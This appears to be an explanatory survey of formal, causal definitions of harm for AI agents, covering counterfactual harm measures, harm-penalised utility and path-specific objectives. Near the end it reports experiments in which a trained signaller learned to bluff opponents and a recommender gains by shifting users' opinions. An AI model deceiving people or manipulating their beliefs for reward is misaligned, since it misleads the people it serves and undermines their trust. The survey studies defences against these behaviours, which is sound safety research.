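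Bob's outcome O equals its utility: 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the fence injures him, and 0 if the collision injures him. The manufacturer's model has two actions, F = 0 (do nothing) and F = 1 (steer into the fence). FH = 1 if the car hits the fence, and CH = 1 if it hits the stationary car. With the stationary car in the way, FH = F and CH = 1 − FH. In the actual case, F = 1, FH = 1, CH = 0 and O = 0.5. Bob later argues that the model should have a third action, F = 2, for alerting him. He says he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back.

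| Alternative to hitting the fence | Held fixed | Bob's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (F = 0) | CH = 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing (F = 0) | Nothing | 0 |
| Alert Bob (F = 2), if he is right about his driving | Nothing | 1 |

If the default is 1, H1 holds. In the manufacturer's model, Bob is unhurt when CH is held at 0 and F is set to 0. Steering into the fence rather than doing nothing therefore caused him to be mildly injured rather than unhurt, so H2 holds and the car harmed him. But with nothing held fixed, doing nothing gives a utility of 0, which is worse than 0.5, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict.

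The verdict of harm depends on an odd situation in which the car drives straight at an obstacle and doesn't hit it. The philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg considered a case with essentially the same structure and concluded that there was no harm. Beckers and colleagues maintain that there was harm, and that the manufacturer can say it was justified. They don't find this strange, because they treat harm as a morally neutral notion, under which even a forest fire can harm people.

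Once alerting Bob is an option, the car has an alternative that would have left him unhurt. H3 holds for this alternative because 0.5 ≤ 1, so the car strictly harmed him. The two sides agree about the utilities and the default but disagree about which values F can take. That depends on whether Bob could have reacted in time, which people can investigate.

The choice between harm and strict harm changes which actions a constraint permits. Suppose the car has only the manufacturer's two options. Hitting the fence harms Bob, and doing nothing also harms him, because steering into the fence would have given him a utility of 0.5 rather than 0. A rule against all harm therefore forbids both options. A rule against strict harm sensibly permits hitting the fence and forbids doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues note that, in general, if an action harms someone relative to an alternative without strictly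 harming them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them.

A rule against strict harm can still leave no permitted action. In one of their examples, a parent must choose which of two children will live, and the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chosen child's survival is held fixed, switching the choice saves both children, so H2 holds. H3 holds because the utilities are equal. Each choice therefore strictly harms the parent. The example is also hard to reconcile with their instruction to treat the outcome as a single whole, since it holds one child's fate fixed while the other's changes.

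### Degrees, probabilities and many people

H1 to H3 give a yes-or-no verdict about one person in a known context. An agent that has yet to act doesn't know the context, and it may have to choose between a small chance of a death and a large chance of a bruise. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, therefore define an amount of harm. For an alternative that satisfies the contrastive test, it is

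max(0, min(d, v(o′)) − v(o))

and the harm of the action is the largest such amount over all the alternatives. This is the shortfall from the default or from the best outcome that the test allows, whichever is lower.

For example, Alice owes $100 for a meal. A tip of n dollars has utility n/100 for the waiter, and the customary 20% tip sets the default utility at 0.2. The restaurant takes only cash tips, and Alice has only $5 in cash. If she leaves all of it, she does no harm. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had $30, any tip of $20 or more would do no harm, although maximising the waiter's utility would require her to leave all $30. In a refinement, the default is an interval, and an outcome is harmful below it, beneficial above it and neither inside it. If a birthday present is expected to cost between $15 and $20, a cheaper one harms the child and a more expensive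 one benefits the child.

The paper drops H3 on the grounds that it rarely matters. Harm and strict harm differ only when there are at least three outcomes, the frozen test gives a better outcome than the alternative would really have produced, and that real outcome is worse than what happened. Such cases may be rare in general, but software that chooses between two crashes is designed for them. In the manufacturer's two-option model, the formula gives a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for doing nothing. If the fence injury were slightly worse, with a utility of 0.4, the harms would be 0.6 and 0.4, and a car that minimised harm would drive into the stationary car. The paper mentions a variant that counts harm as zero whenever H3 fails, and a constraint on emergency manoeuvres needs something like it.

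When the context is unknown, one can calculate expected harm by multiplying the harm in each context by that context's probability and adding up the results. For example, a patient might have a choice between medication, which keeps him stable (utility 0.5), and surgery, which has a 90% chance of curing him (utility 1) and otherwise kills him (utility 0). Surgery has the higher expected utility, 0.9 against 0.5. If the default is 1, it also has the lower expected harm, 0.05 against 0.45 for medication. (The paper gives 0.1 and 0.5, which lead to the same choice.) If the default is instead 0.5 because the patient has got used to life on medication, medication does no harm and surgery still has an expected harm of 0.05, so minimising harm favours medication. The paper presents this as capturing the idea that one shouldn't gamble when a good enough outcome is certain.

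Probabilities of harm are less suited to the fixed threshold of a guardrail. Consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. Beckers and colleagues set the default at being cured, assume the effects are independent, and count every available option as an alternative. Treatment 2 harms the 20% it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die under it and four in five of those would have lived on Treatment 2. By the same reasoning, withholding treatment harms 46%. A checker with a 10% threshold would forbid all three, so the doctor would have to rank the options by harm and take the lowest. (Richens and colleagues, who devised the example, compare each treatment with no treatment and get lower figures.)

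Expected harm also conflicts with some common preferences. Suppose the risk of a fatal accident on a trip is 1 in a million at the speed limit and half that at 80% of the limit. Arriving quickly has a utility of 1, arriving late 0.9, and dying −1,000,000. Driving slower then has higher expected utility and lower expected harm, yet most people drive at the limit and want a driverless car that does the same. Beckers and colleagues accommodate this with a *probability weighting function*, which replaces each context's probability with the weight people give it. If people treat 1 in 2,000,000 as zero, driving at the limit does less weighted harm.

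This describes drivers well enough, but building it into a constraint is questionable. Over a billion trips, the faster policy would kill about 500 more people, and the weighted measure would count none of them. According to the paper, policymakers must weigh what people do against what they ought to do. Another, more technical weakness is that the weights apply to single contexts. Adding an irrelevant background variable with 20,000 equally likely values would split a 1% risk into pieces of 1 in 2,000,000 each, and the weighted harm would fall to zero.

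The simplest way to measure harm to several people is to add up the harm to each. Beckers and colleagues argue that this avoids a well-known problem with maximising utility. Suppose five patients will die without transplants, and a healthy passer-by, Billy, has the organs they need. Killing Billy maximises total utility. Beckers and colleagues say that if the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. This argument holds only if a patient's "current state" includes dying of the disease. If the default for the patients is staying alive, then under H1 and H2 refusing to operate harms all five, and killing Billy again does less total harm.

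Adding up harms also ignores who bears them. A policy that does one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 looks much worse if all 1,000 belong to one poor minority than if they are picked at random. The paper's remedy is to list the protected groups in advance and add a fixed penalty whenever the average harm in one of them exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. If the penalty is large enough, any policy that avoids this disproportionate harm ranks above any policy that doesn't. Someone also has to choose the list, the penalty and the margin.

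### The expectation that models will be small

In the worst case, deciding whether an action harms someone is intractable, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. The 2022 version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* called this unlikely to be a problem in practice. It expected models of harm to have few variables with few values each, or to cover many individuals with one small model, so that a program could try every possibility. The 2024 journal version says only that complexity will not be a problem for many applications, and that a policymaker who faces many variables may want to build a simpler, more abstract model, which is also easier to think about. *Quantifying Harm* adds that large policy decisions probably have symmetries that reduce the work, and that the but-for test, which takes much less computation, often suffices.

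Their worked examples are all small. For example, Bob's crash needs only four variables once the stationary car is in the way. Richens and colleagues reply that even their own simple model of a drug's effects has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so the possibilities can't be listed and tried one by one.

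## Harm as a comparison with a default action

Richens and colleagues measure harm by asking how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken a default action, which is named in advance. Beckers and colleagues instead ask whether any alternative would have turned out better, and they let the checker hold fixed whatever facts help to answer that. The single comparison with a default avoids a search through sets of variables to hold fixed, and it gives an amount of harm that an agent can weigh against benefit.

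This definition starts from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. That account leaves open what the agent would have done instead, so the definition compares the action with a default action. For a medicine the default might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it might be standard clinical practice. The user of the definition chooses the default, much as a researcher chooses the control group in a trial. Most disputes about the approach start from its lack of a general method for making that choice.

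### The formula

Write a for the action taken, ā for the default action, y for the outcome, and x for circumstances that the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history. U(a, x, y) is the utility of the person affected, which may have nothing to do with what the agent wants. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

where Y_ā is the outcome the same person would have had under the default, and the sum runs over its possible values y*. (For continuous outcomes the sum becomes an integral.) To evaluate it, a checker uses what actually happened to work out how probable each context is. It then sets the action to the default in each of those contexts and solves the equations again. Finally it averages the shortfalls in utility, counting zero wherever the person would have been no better off.

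Suppose the default action on the ward is to leave the generator on, and utility is 1 if the ward is lit and 0.2 if it is dark. If the agent switches the generator off, the harm is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if the storm comes and zero if it turns away. With a forecast 5% chance of the storm coming, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

Benefit, b, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Theorem 1 connects the two:

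E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

An action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. In each context, the person is either better off than under the default or not, so benefit minus harm is the difference between the two utilities. Averaging over contexts gives this result. Two actions can therefore have the same expected utility but very different expected harms, as long as their expected benefits differ by the same amount.

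### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues' main example of this comparison is the disease from the previous section, which kills half of untreated patients. In their model, three hidden traits vary independently across patients. Half of patients are robust and recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients on treatment 1 recover if they are robust or not resistant, and patients on treatment 2 recover if they are not allergic.

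Treatment 1 fails only for patients who are both resistant and not robust, who make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of all patients. Treatment 2 fails for the 20% who are allergic. Either way 80% survive, so an agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either treatment.

If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because anyone who dies on it was not robust and would have died anyway. Anyone who dies on treatment 2 was allergic, but half of allergic patients are robust and would have recovered without treatment. So 10% of patients given treatment 2 die from it when they would otherwise have lived.

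| Share of all patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, and would have died untreated | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Die, and would have lived untreated | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points over the default, as Theorem 1 requires: benefit minus harm is 30 − 0 for treatment 1 and 40 − 10 for treatment 2. The 10% harm rate depends on the model, though. If only patients who were not robust could be allergic, treatment 2 would harm nobody and 80% of patients would still survive, so a trial that records only survival cannot distinguish the two treatments.

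### Fires and sharpshooters

The formula is a but-for test that also measures the amount of harm, so it fails on the two-cause fire as that test does. If the default is to drop no match, the formula gives the arsonist's harm as zero, because the fire would have happened anyway.

Richens and colleagues offer a variant of the formula for cases like Batman's, where a heart attack kills him just before the cannonball would have. The variant counts only effects along chosen causal routes, so it can measure what the heart attack did to him while ignoring that it preempted the cannonball. It doesn't help with the fire. The lightning strikes whether or not anybody drops a match, so no causal route from the match runs through the lightning that the variant could ignore.

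The single comparison with a default action does better in a case raised against Beckers and colleagues. A soldier is drowning, and his officer is on the bank with a duty to help if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot dead. The soldier would also have died if the officer had attempted the rescue, so the harm is zero compared with that default.

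Under conditions H1 and H2, the officer harmed the soldier. The first sharpshooter did not fire. If we hold that fixed and send the officer into the water, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. The harm even counts as strict, because with nothing held fixed the soldier dies whether or not the officer enters the water, and H3 allows ties. This is a bad result for a definition meant to run inside a machine. It comes from holding facts fixed, which gave the right answer for the cannonball.

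### A price on harm

Theorem 1 means that an agent maximising expected utility will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To change that exchange rate, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with a *harm-penalised utility*:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0 the agent is indifferent to harm. Above zero, it requires 1 + λ units of expected benefit for each unit of expected harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the agent picks treatment 1, which harms nobody. Treatment 2 saves four patients for each one it kills, so if it is the only treatment available, the agent will use it as long as λ is below 3.

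This approach penalizes harm, whereas the guardrail in the first section limits it. A checker could also limit expected harm, and a ceiling of 5% would forbid treatment 2 and allow treatment 1.

An example with an investment assistant shows how aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. Alice has $80 in the stock market and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can multiply her stake by any K from 0 to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default action is to leave the investment unchanged (K = 1).

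An assistant that maximises expected return chooses K = 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the return. It never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, because the trade leaves the market's variance in place and the assistant penalizes it for that variance. With a small penalty coefficient the assistant multiplies the stake, and with a coefficient above about 0.003 it cancels the investment, which leaves Alice $30 worse off on average than the trade would have. The assistant does prefer the trade to leaving the investment alone, because both have the same variance, but it always prefers either cancelling or a bigger stake to the trade.

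A harm-averse assistant counts no harm from the trade, since Alice ends up $10 ahead whatever the market does. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because the market would often have paid her more than $80. The assistant therefore never cancels. It makes the trade when λ is above about 11.9, and below that it chooses K = 20, exactly like the assistant that only cares about returns. It chooses K = 20 even at λ = 10, which requires $11 of expected benefit for each dollar of expected harm, because the average return on Alice's stake is high enough to meet that requirement. Harm aversion corrects how losses are attributed, but someone still has to find the right λ.

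### Objectives computed from outcomes alone

Richens and colleagues argue that, in general, an agent cannot be given the same caution without counterfactuals, for example by training it on feedback from people who penalise harmful choices. They call an objective *factual* if it is the expected value of some score J(a, x, y), computed from the action a, the circumstances x and the outcome y. Expected utility, cost functions and the cumulative rewards of reinforcement learning are all factual.

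An action is needlessly harmful, or *strictly harmful*, if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. (This differs from the strict harm of H3.) An objective is strictly harmful if some policy that maximises it sometimes takes such an action. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available, and so is the objective of maximising survival.

The theorems concern changes to how outcomes depend on actions, which can come from the equations or from the mix of hidden traits in the population. They also assume that the best outcome under each action is better for the person than the worst outcome under any other. For a patient, this assumption fails only if, for example, dying with treatment is better than surviving without it.

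- Theorem 2: for any utility function, environment and default action, maximising the expected harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful, provided λ is above zero.
- Theorem 3: if the default and one other action overlap, there is a changed environment in which maximising the person's own expected utility is strictly harmful.
- Theorem 4: if the default and two other actions overlap, then for any factual objective there is a changed environment in which that objective is strictly harmful, even if the agent trains afresh there.

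Theorem 2 follows almost immediately. If another action had at least as much utility as the chosen one and less harm, it would have had a higher score, and the agent would have chosen it.

The proof of Theorem 3 constructs an environment in which the default action and the alternative have the same expected utility, but the alternative does some harm. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, so it may choose the harmful one. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the default would prevent this in the constructed environment.

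Theorem 4 is harder to avoid, as the two treatments show. In a hypothetical second world with their effects swapped, treatment 1 kills allergic patients and treatment 2 harms nobody. In both worlds, 80% of patients survive on either treatment. An objective that depends only on treatments and outcomes must therefore give each treatment the same score in both worlds. If it scores treatment 1 higher, it favours the harmful treatment in the second world, and if it scores treatment 2 higher, it favours the harmful one in the first. If it scores them equally, it gives no reason to avoid the harmful treatment in either world.

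"Any factual objective" is slightly too strong, because the proof makes the agent choose between options other than the pure default. An objective that rewards the agent only for taking the default is also factual, and it is never strictly harmful, since the default causes no harm relative to itself. This exception has little practical use, as that agent would let half of its patients die in the example, but it means the theorem concerns agents that sometimes depart from the default.

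A more serious qualification is that the two worlds produce identical data. The harm-averse agent chooses correctly in both only because Theorem 2 assumes it knows the true causal model. If it had to learn the model from survival records, it could not tell the worlds apart any better than the other agents could. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a known model, and suggest using the largest harm consistent with the data when the model isn't known. That figure is 20% for both treatments, so an agent with λ above 1.5 would refuse to give either, including the one that harms nobody.

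For trained systems, the theorems prove that a bad environment exists, but not how likely it is or how close it is to the environments in which anyone would deploy the system. The paper's example is a thought experiment about an assistant that manages Alice's health, trained on feedback from her and from clinicians who penalise departures from standard treatment. The assistant looks safe and its makers deploy it widely, but in some changed environment it chooses needlessly harmful treatments. Nobody trained such a system to test this.

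Richer feedback would also reduce the danger. If clinicians record why each patient died, the score can depend on the cause of death, and a damaging change would have to leave those records looking the same too. The theorem still applies, but the environments it describes become more contrived. Richens and colleagues do not claim that harm aversion makes an agent safe. They note that it could still fail because of wrong models, unsafe exploration or a lack of robustness.

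### The dose of aripiprazole

Their one application to real data concerns aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. From a published meta-analysis of randomised trials they take a model of how far a daily dose of a milligrams reduces a patient's symptoms, measured on a standard scale:

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

The function f is a smooth curve that grows faster than the dose. θ₁ averages 0.937 and θ₂ averages −1.156, so the average effect rises with the dose and then falls. Both coefficients vary at random, so some patients do worse on the drug than they would have without it, and the variation in the effect grows with the dose. The default is a dose of zero, and the utility is the improvement y. The noise ε cancels in the comparison because each patient has the same ε at every dose in the model.

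The best dose is 19.3 mg a day with λ = 0 and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the best dose, the average effect barely changes as the dose rises, while the harm climbs steeply. Lowering the dose enough to lose 0.2% of the effect therefore halves the harm, and losing 2% of the effect removes 90% of the harm.

Richens and colleagues conclude that ignoring harm will often lead to extreme harm, but their own parameters don't support this for aripiprazole. Put into their formula, the parameters give an expected harm at 19.3 mg of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10.4 points. Roughly one patient in 240 does worse than on no drug. The 90% is therefore a percentage of a very small harm, which is why λ has to be as high as 100 to move the dose by 2 mg. The model also leaves out side effects, which are a common reason for keeping a dose down. The study does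 show that harm can be very sensitive to choices that hardly affect the average outcome, and that would matter a good deal for a more dangerous drug.

Richens and colleagues use the same model to show how a factual objective can fail. A risk-averse agent, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, also settles on lower doses. They then change the model so that untreated patients vary widely and the drug reduces this variation, by adding a noise term that shrinks as the dose rises. They report that the risk-averse dose is then both worse on average and more harmful than the best dose.

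Whether the risk-averse agent's lower dose is more harmful depends on how the noise is modelled. The paper's general formula for harm treats all the noise as one quantity per patient, so a patient who would do unusually well untreated also does unusually well on the drug. Under that assumption, the lower dose is more harmful, as the paper claims. If the extra noise is a separate trait, as in the paper's new equation, the lower dose is less harmful. Both assumptions give the same distribution of outcomes at every dose.

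### Later uses of the idea

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) describes the system that comes closest to an enforceable constraint. The software helps people classify things by narrowing the possible answers to a short list, from which they must choose. The default is the person working alone. The software does harm when someone who would have answered correctly alone gets it wrong because the right answer was missing from the list. Under certain assumptions, the method keeps the frequency of such harm below a level that the user sets. Tests on human predictions from two earlier studies showed that reducing harm also reduced accuracy somewhat.

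In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues sketch how to extend the penalty to reinforcement learning, where an agent makes a series of decisions, by subtracting λ times the harm from the reward at every step. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) built and tested a very similar method in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on a separate line of work in statistics. At each step, their agent's reward is the outcome minus β times the *harm rate*, the probability that the patient does worse than under a fixed reference treatment. Unlike h, the harm rate measures how often harm occurs but not how severe it is, though they also give a version that measures severity.

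They trained it on the records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations.

| Policy | Estimated outcome (higher is better) | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments recorded in the data | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Maximise outcome only | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Penalty β = 3 | 5.32 to 5.70 | 12.2% to 13.0% |
| Penalty β = 7 | 4.90 to 5.10 | 6.5% to 7.7% |

The heavier penalty cuts the harm rate by more than 70% and lowers the outcome by 16% to 19%. Li and colleagues call the outcomes comparable, which is a generous description. The ranges arise because the harm rate depends on how closely a patient's outcome under one treatment tracks the same patient's outcome under another. This correlation cannot be observed, so they tried values of 0, 0.5 and 1. By their own formula, the harm rate should change with the correlation, but they report exactly 26.8% at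 all three values for the policy that ignores harm. This makes the check less reassuring than it looks. The harm in the last column is also an estimate from the same kind of formula that they used to train the agent, not a count of patients who did worse.

Other recent work takes the comparison with a default as given and studies what people can learn about it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI system's "counterfactual harm gap" as the harm that the system itself expects from a decision compared with a baseline decision. It proves that an observer can infer this gap approximately from the system's behaviour, which would be useful to anyone checking an agent whose causal model they cannot inspect. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of people whom a treatment leaves worse off, separately for its direct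 effects and for those that pass through an intermediate step such as drug toxicity. They can give only upper and lower limits for each share.

Sawant and Stensrud object to defining harm as a comparison with a default action. With three tuberculosis treatments, they find that B can be less harmful than A, and C less harmful than B, while C is more harmful than A. This circle arises when each treatment serves as the default for another. A single default for all three would prevent it, because each treatment would then have one expected harm by which to rank it.

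## Removing the incentive to act through harmful routes

The methods of Beckers and colleagues and of Richens and colleagues both require someone to say how well off a person is in every possible outcome. For some outcomes, such as a change in somebody's political opinions, few people would want engineers to make that judgment. Farquhar and colleagues instead train the agent so that it gains nothing by influencing such *delicate* parts of the world.

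A reward for something delicate can be hard to specify for several reasons. People may have no ethical ranking of the possibilities, or may not trust the designers to describe one. The delicate thing may be the machinery that computes the reward, in which case an agent that tampered with it could also disable the penalty for tampering. The law may forbid the reward, as it would forbid rewarding a trading program for moving a market price. Or the designers may want a division of labour, like the one in which judges are expected to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

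### Decisions, rewards and the paths between them

The method relies on *causal influence diagrams*, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses to analyse which variables an agent benefits from influencing. Each diagram is a causal graph, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first appears in the second's structural equation. Some nodes represent the agent's decisions and others its *utility*, which here means its own reward, not anyone's wellbeing. Arrows into a decision come from the variables the agent knows when it decides. A decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it knows. Once the policy supplies that equation, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model.

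In their example, a recommender system decides which posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. Suppose the chances of a click are as follows:

| Posts shown | User's opinions | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | As they are after calm posts | 30% |
| Angry | As they would be after calm posts | 25% |
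| Angry | As they are after angry posts | 60% |

An agent that maximises clicks shows angry posts. To find out whether it gains by influencing opinions, we can keep the angry posts and put the opinions back to what they would have been after calm ones. The chance of a click falls from 60% to 25%, so the agent does gain by influencing them. Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. Write U for the utility, d for some decision, and U with the subscript X_d for the utility when variable X takes the value it would have had under d while the agent's policy stays the same. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

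E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

where pa is what the agent knows when it decides.

The graphical test for this incentive needs no numbers. A diagram allows an incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so swapping X's value makes no difference. If there is a path, the incentive exists under some choice of equations, but the path doesn't show whether it exists under the actual equations or how strong it is. The test also depends on the arrows in the diagram, and an agent that drew its own diagram could leave one out.

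Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, so that changes in the user's opinions cannot affect the reward. But the model must predict what the user would click with their original opinions. If it predicted the clicks of someone who had already read the earlier posts, the incentive to change opinions would return. One way to avoid this is to train the model on how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

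### Rewarding part of an effect

Path-specific objectives generalise that remedy. They rest on the *path-specific effect*, which Pearl defined in 2001 as the effect of an action along chosen routes only. To calculate it:

1. Choose a default action and solve the equations, recording the value of every variable.
2. Switch to the new action and solve the equations again. Along each permitted arrow, pass on the new value. Along each forbidden arrow, pass on the recorded one.
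3. Subtract the outcome in step 1 from the outcome in step 2.

Suppose calm posts are the default and the arrow from posts to opinions is forbidden. The path-specific effect of angry posts is then 25% − 30%, a loss of 5 percentage points, while their total effect is a gain of 30 points. An agent trained on the total effect therefore shows angry posts, and one trained on the path-specific effect shows calm ones.

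An agent that acts over many steps needs a slightly longer definition. Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world at each step into a delicate part Z and a *robust* part S, which is everything else. They forbid every arrow into Z from the agent's actions and from S, from the current decision onwards, and they assume some policy π for the agent's later actions. For an action a and a default action ā, they prove that the *path-specific objective* is, up to a constant,

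U_{π, Z_ā, a}

This is the total reward if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards, while the delicate part, Z, behaves as it would have under the default. In the modified graph, no path runs from the action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no control incentive over Z.

The default action has a smaller job here than it has for Richens and colleagues, since it only supplies a value for Z. Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate that value:

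- Under a *policy baseline*, the designer picks a trustworthy policy and simulates how Z would have evolved if the agent had followed it. They regard this as the most principled option, but it needs a good simulator.
- With a *state baseline*, the designer writes a rule for how Z tends to evolve, given the previous state.
- A *fixed state* keeps Z at its current value, which is reasonable if it changes little. Everitt and colleagues' model of the original user is an example.

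Whichever option the designer chooses, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects. If the designer uses the way Z actually evolves under the agent's policy, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Barging past someone to reach an ice cream

Suppose an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The delicate state in this example is the person's position.

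| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective and a fixed state evaluates each plan as if the person will stay on the path. Under that assumption, the short way stays blocked even after barging, so that plan earns no reward. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it.

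Farquhar and colleagues also made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. Once the person was in the river, that became the new fixed state, and the agent took the short way. Its average reward was 1.43. If 11 points are deducted for each push, a penalty the agent was never trained on, its average is 0.9, compared with −1 for an ordinary agent that pushes the person deliberately. The penalty would have been easy to include in training here, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody can write one. It is debatable whether an agent should collect the ice cream while somebody is in the river. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent should often respond to changes it didn't seek.

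### The recommender experiment

The second test used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click become more loyal, which means they appear more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. Twenty neural networks make recommendations, and every 10 steps the best ones replace the worst. This selection favours networks that have made their users loyal and predictable.

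Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may properly earn loyalty by being good. They applied the path-specific objective to the score that decides which networks survive. One variant calculated this score with users' original preferences, another with the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and a third by assuming that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

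Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three variants slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The variant based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy and the change in loyalty were about the same as with ordinary training, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier remedy from Krueger and colleagues, which moves the networks between groups of users, reduced drift at first but increased it by the end.

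The objective slowed the drift but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose topics at random changed users' preferences, because the simulation assumes that they come to like what they see. Accurate recommenders cause more drift than random ones because they show the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much drift would have been acceptable, because they did not know what users' preferences ought to be.

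### Harm that nobody gains from

An agent with no incentive to control a delicate variable can still damage it. Everitt and colleagues state that their definition of a control incentive excludes side effects. If a variable has no path to the reward, there is no control incentive on it, even if every optimal policy would change it in the same way.

A path-specific objective may not stop an agent from causing harm as a side effect, as the hospital generator example shows. Suppose the designers reward an agent for saving fuel and mark the ward's power supply as delicate. Switching the generator off saves fuel whether or not the ward goes dark. No path runs from the decision through the ward to the reward, so the path-specific objective leaves the agent's incentive unchanged. The agent switches the generator off, and when the storm comes, the agent is a but-for cause of the blackout. Given the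 forecast, a checker that looks for causes of harm would have forbidden the act.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that a delicate state also be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. The ward's power supply is not stable in this sense. Political opinions may be, since most people think critically and others influence them in many different directions, but this is a guess. If the content that best matches a user's present views also happens to radicalise them, a recommender that aims only to interest that user will radicalise them, even though it gains nothing from the change.

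One bad example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues call stability a matter of degree and note that several earlier proposals depended on it without acknowledging it. The designers must also decide which parts of the world are delicate, which is an ethical decision. They then have to draw a causal graph that includes those parts and observe them at least partly, which is hard when the delicate part is a belief.

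Removing a route also removes any good the agent could do along it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses two small games to compare path-specific objectives with a *shield*, which tests each new policy for deception and keeps the last safe policy if the new one fails.

In the war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It either defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type, such as retreating if weak. A weak signaller earns 2 points if it bluffs by defending, but only 1 if it honestly retreats, because the opponent then attacks. Without a safeguard, the signaller learned to bluff. When the designers cut the arrow from its choice to the opponent's choice, the bluff earned nothing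 and the signaller learned to be honest.

In the other game, the signaller knows a number and earns points only through the other player's bet on that number. Cutting the arrow left the signaller with no way to affect its reward, so it learned nothing, whereas the shielded agent learned to report the number honestly. But the shield needs a safe policy to start from and a formal definition of deception. It also checked every possible situation, which was feasible because the games were small.

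### Effects over several steps

Experiments cannot determine the path-specific effects that this method needs, except for effects within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues take this from a theorem that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005. The problem arises when the action affects a variable W that affects the outcome by two routes, one permitted and one forbidden.

The robust state after the agent's first action affects clicks through both a permitted route and a forbidden one. Suppose a good recommendation today makes a user visit more often. More visits lead to more clicks, which is a permitted route. They also expose the user to more posts, which shifts the user's opinions and so changes later clicks, and that route is forbidden. The objective therefore depends on how many clicks would come from a user who visits often but holds the opinions they would have held after visiting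 rarely. An experiment can't measure this directly, because it can put a user through only one of these histories.

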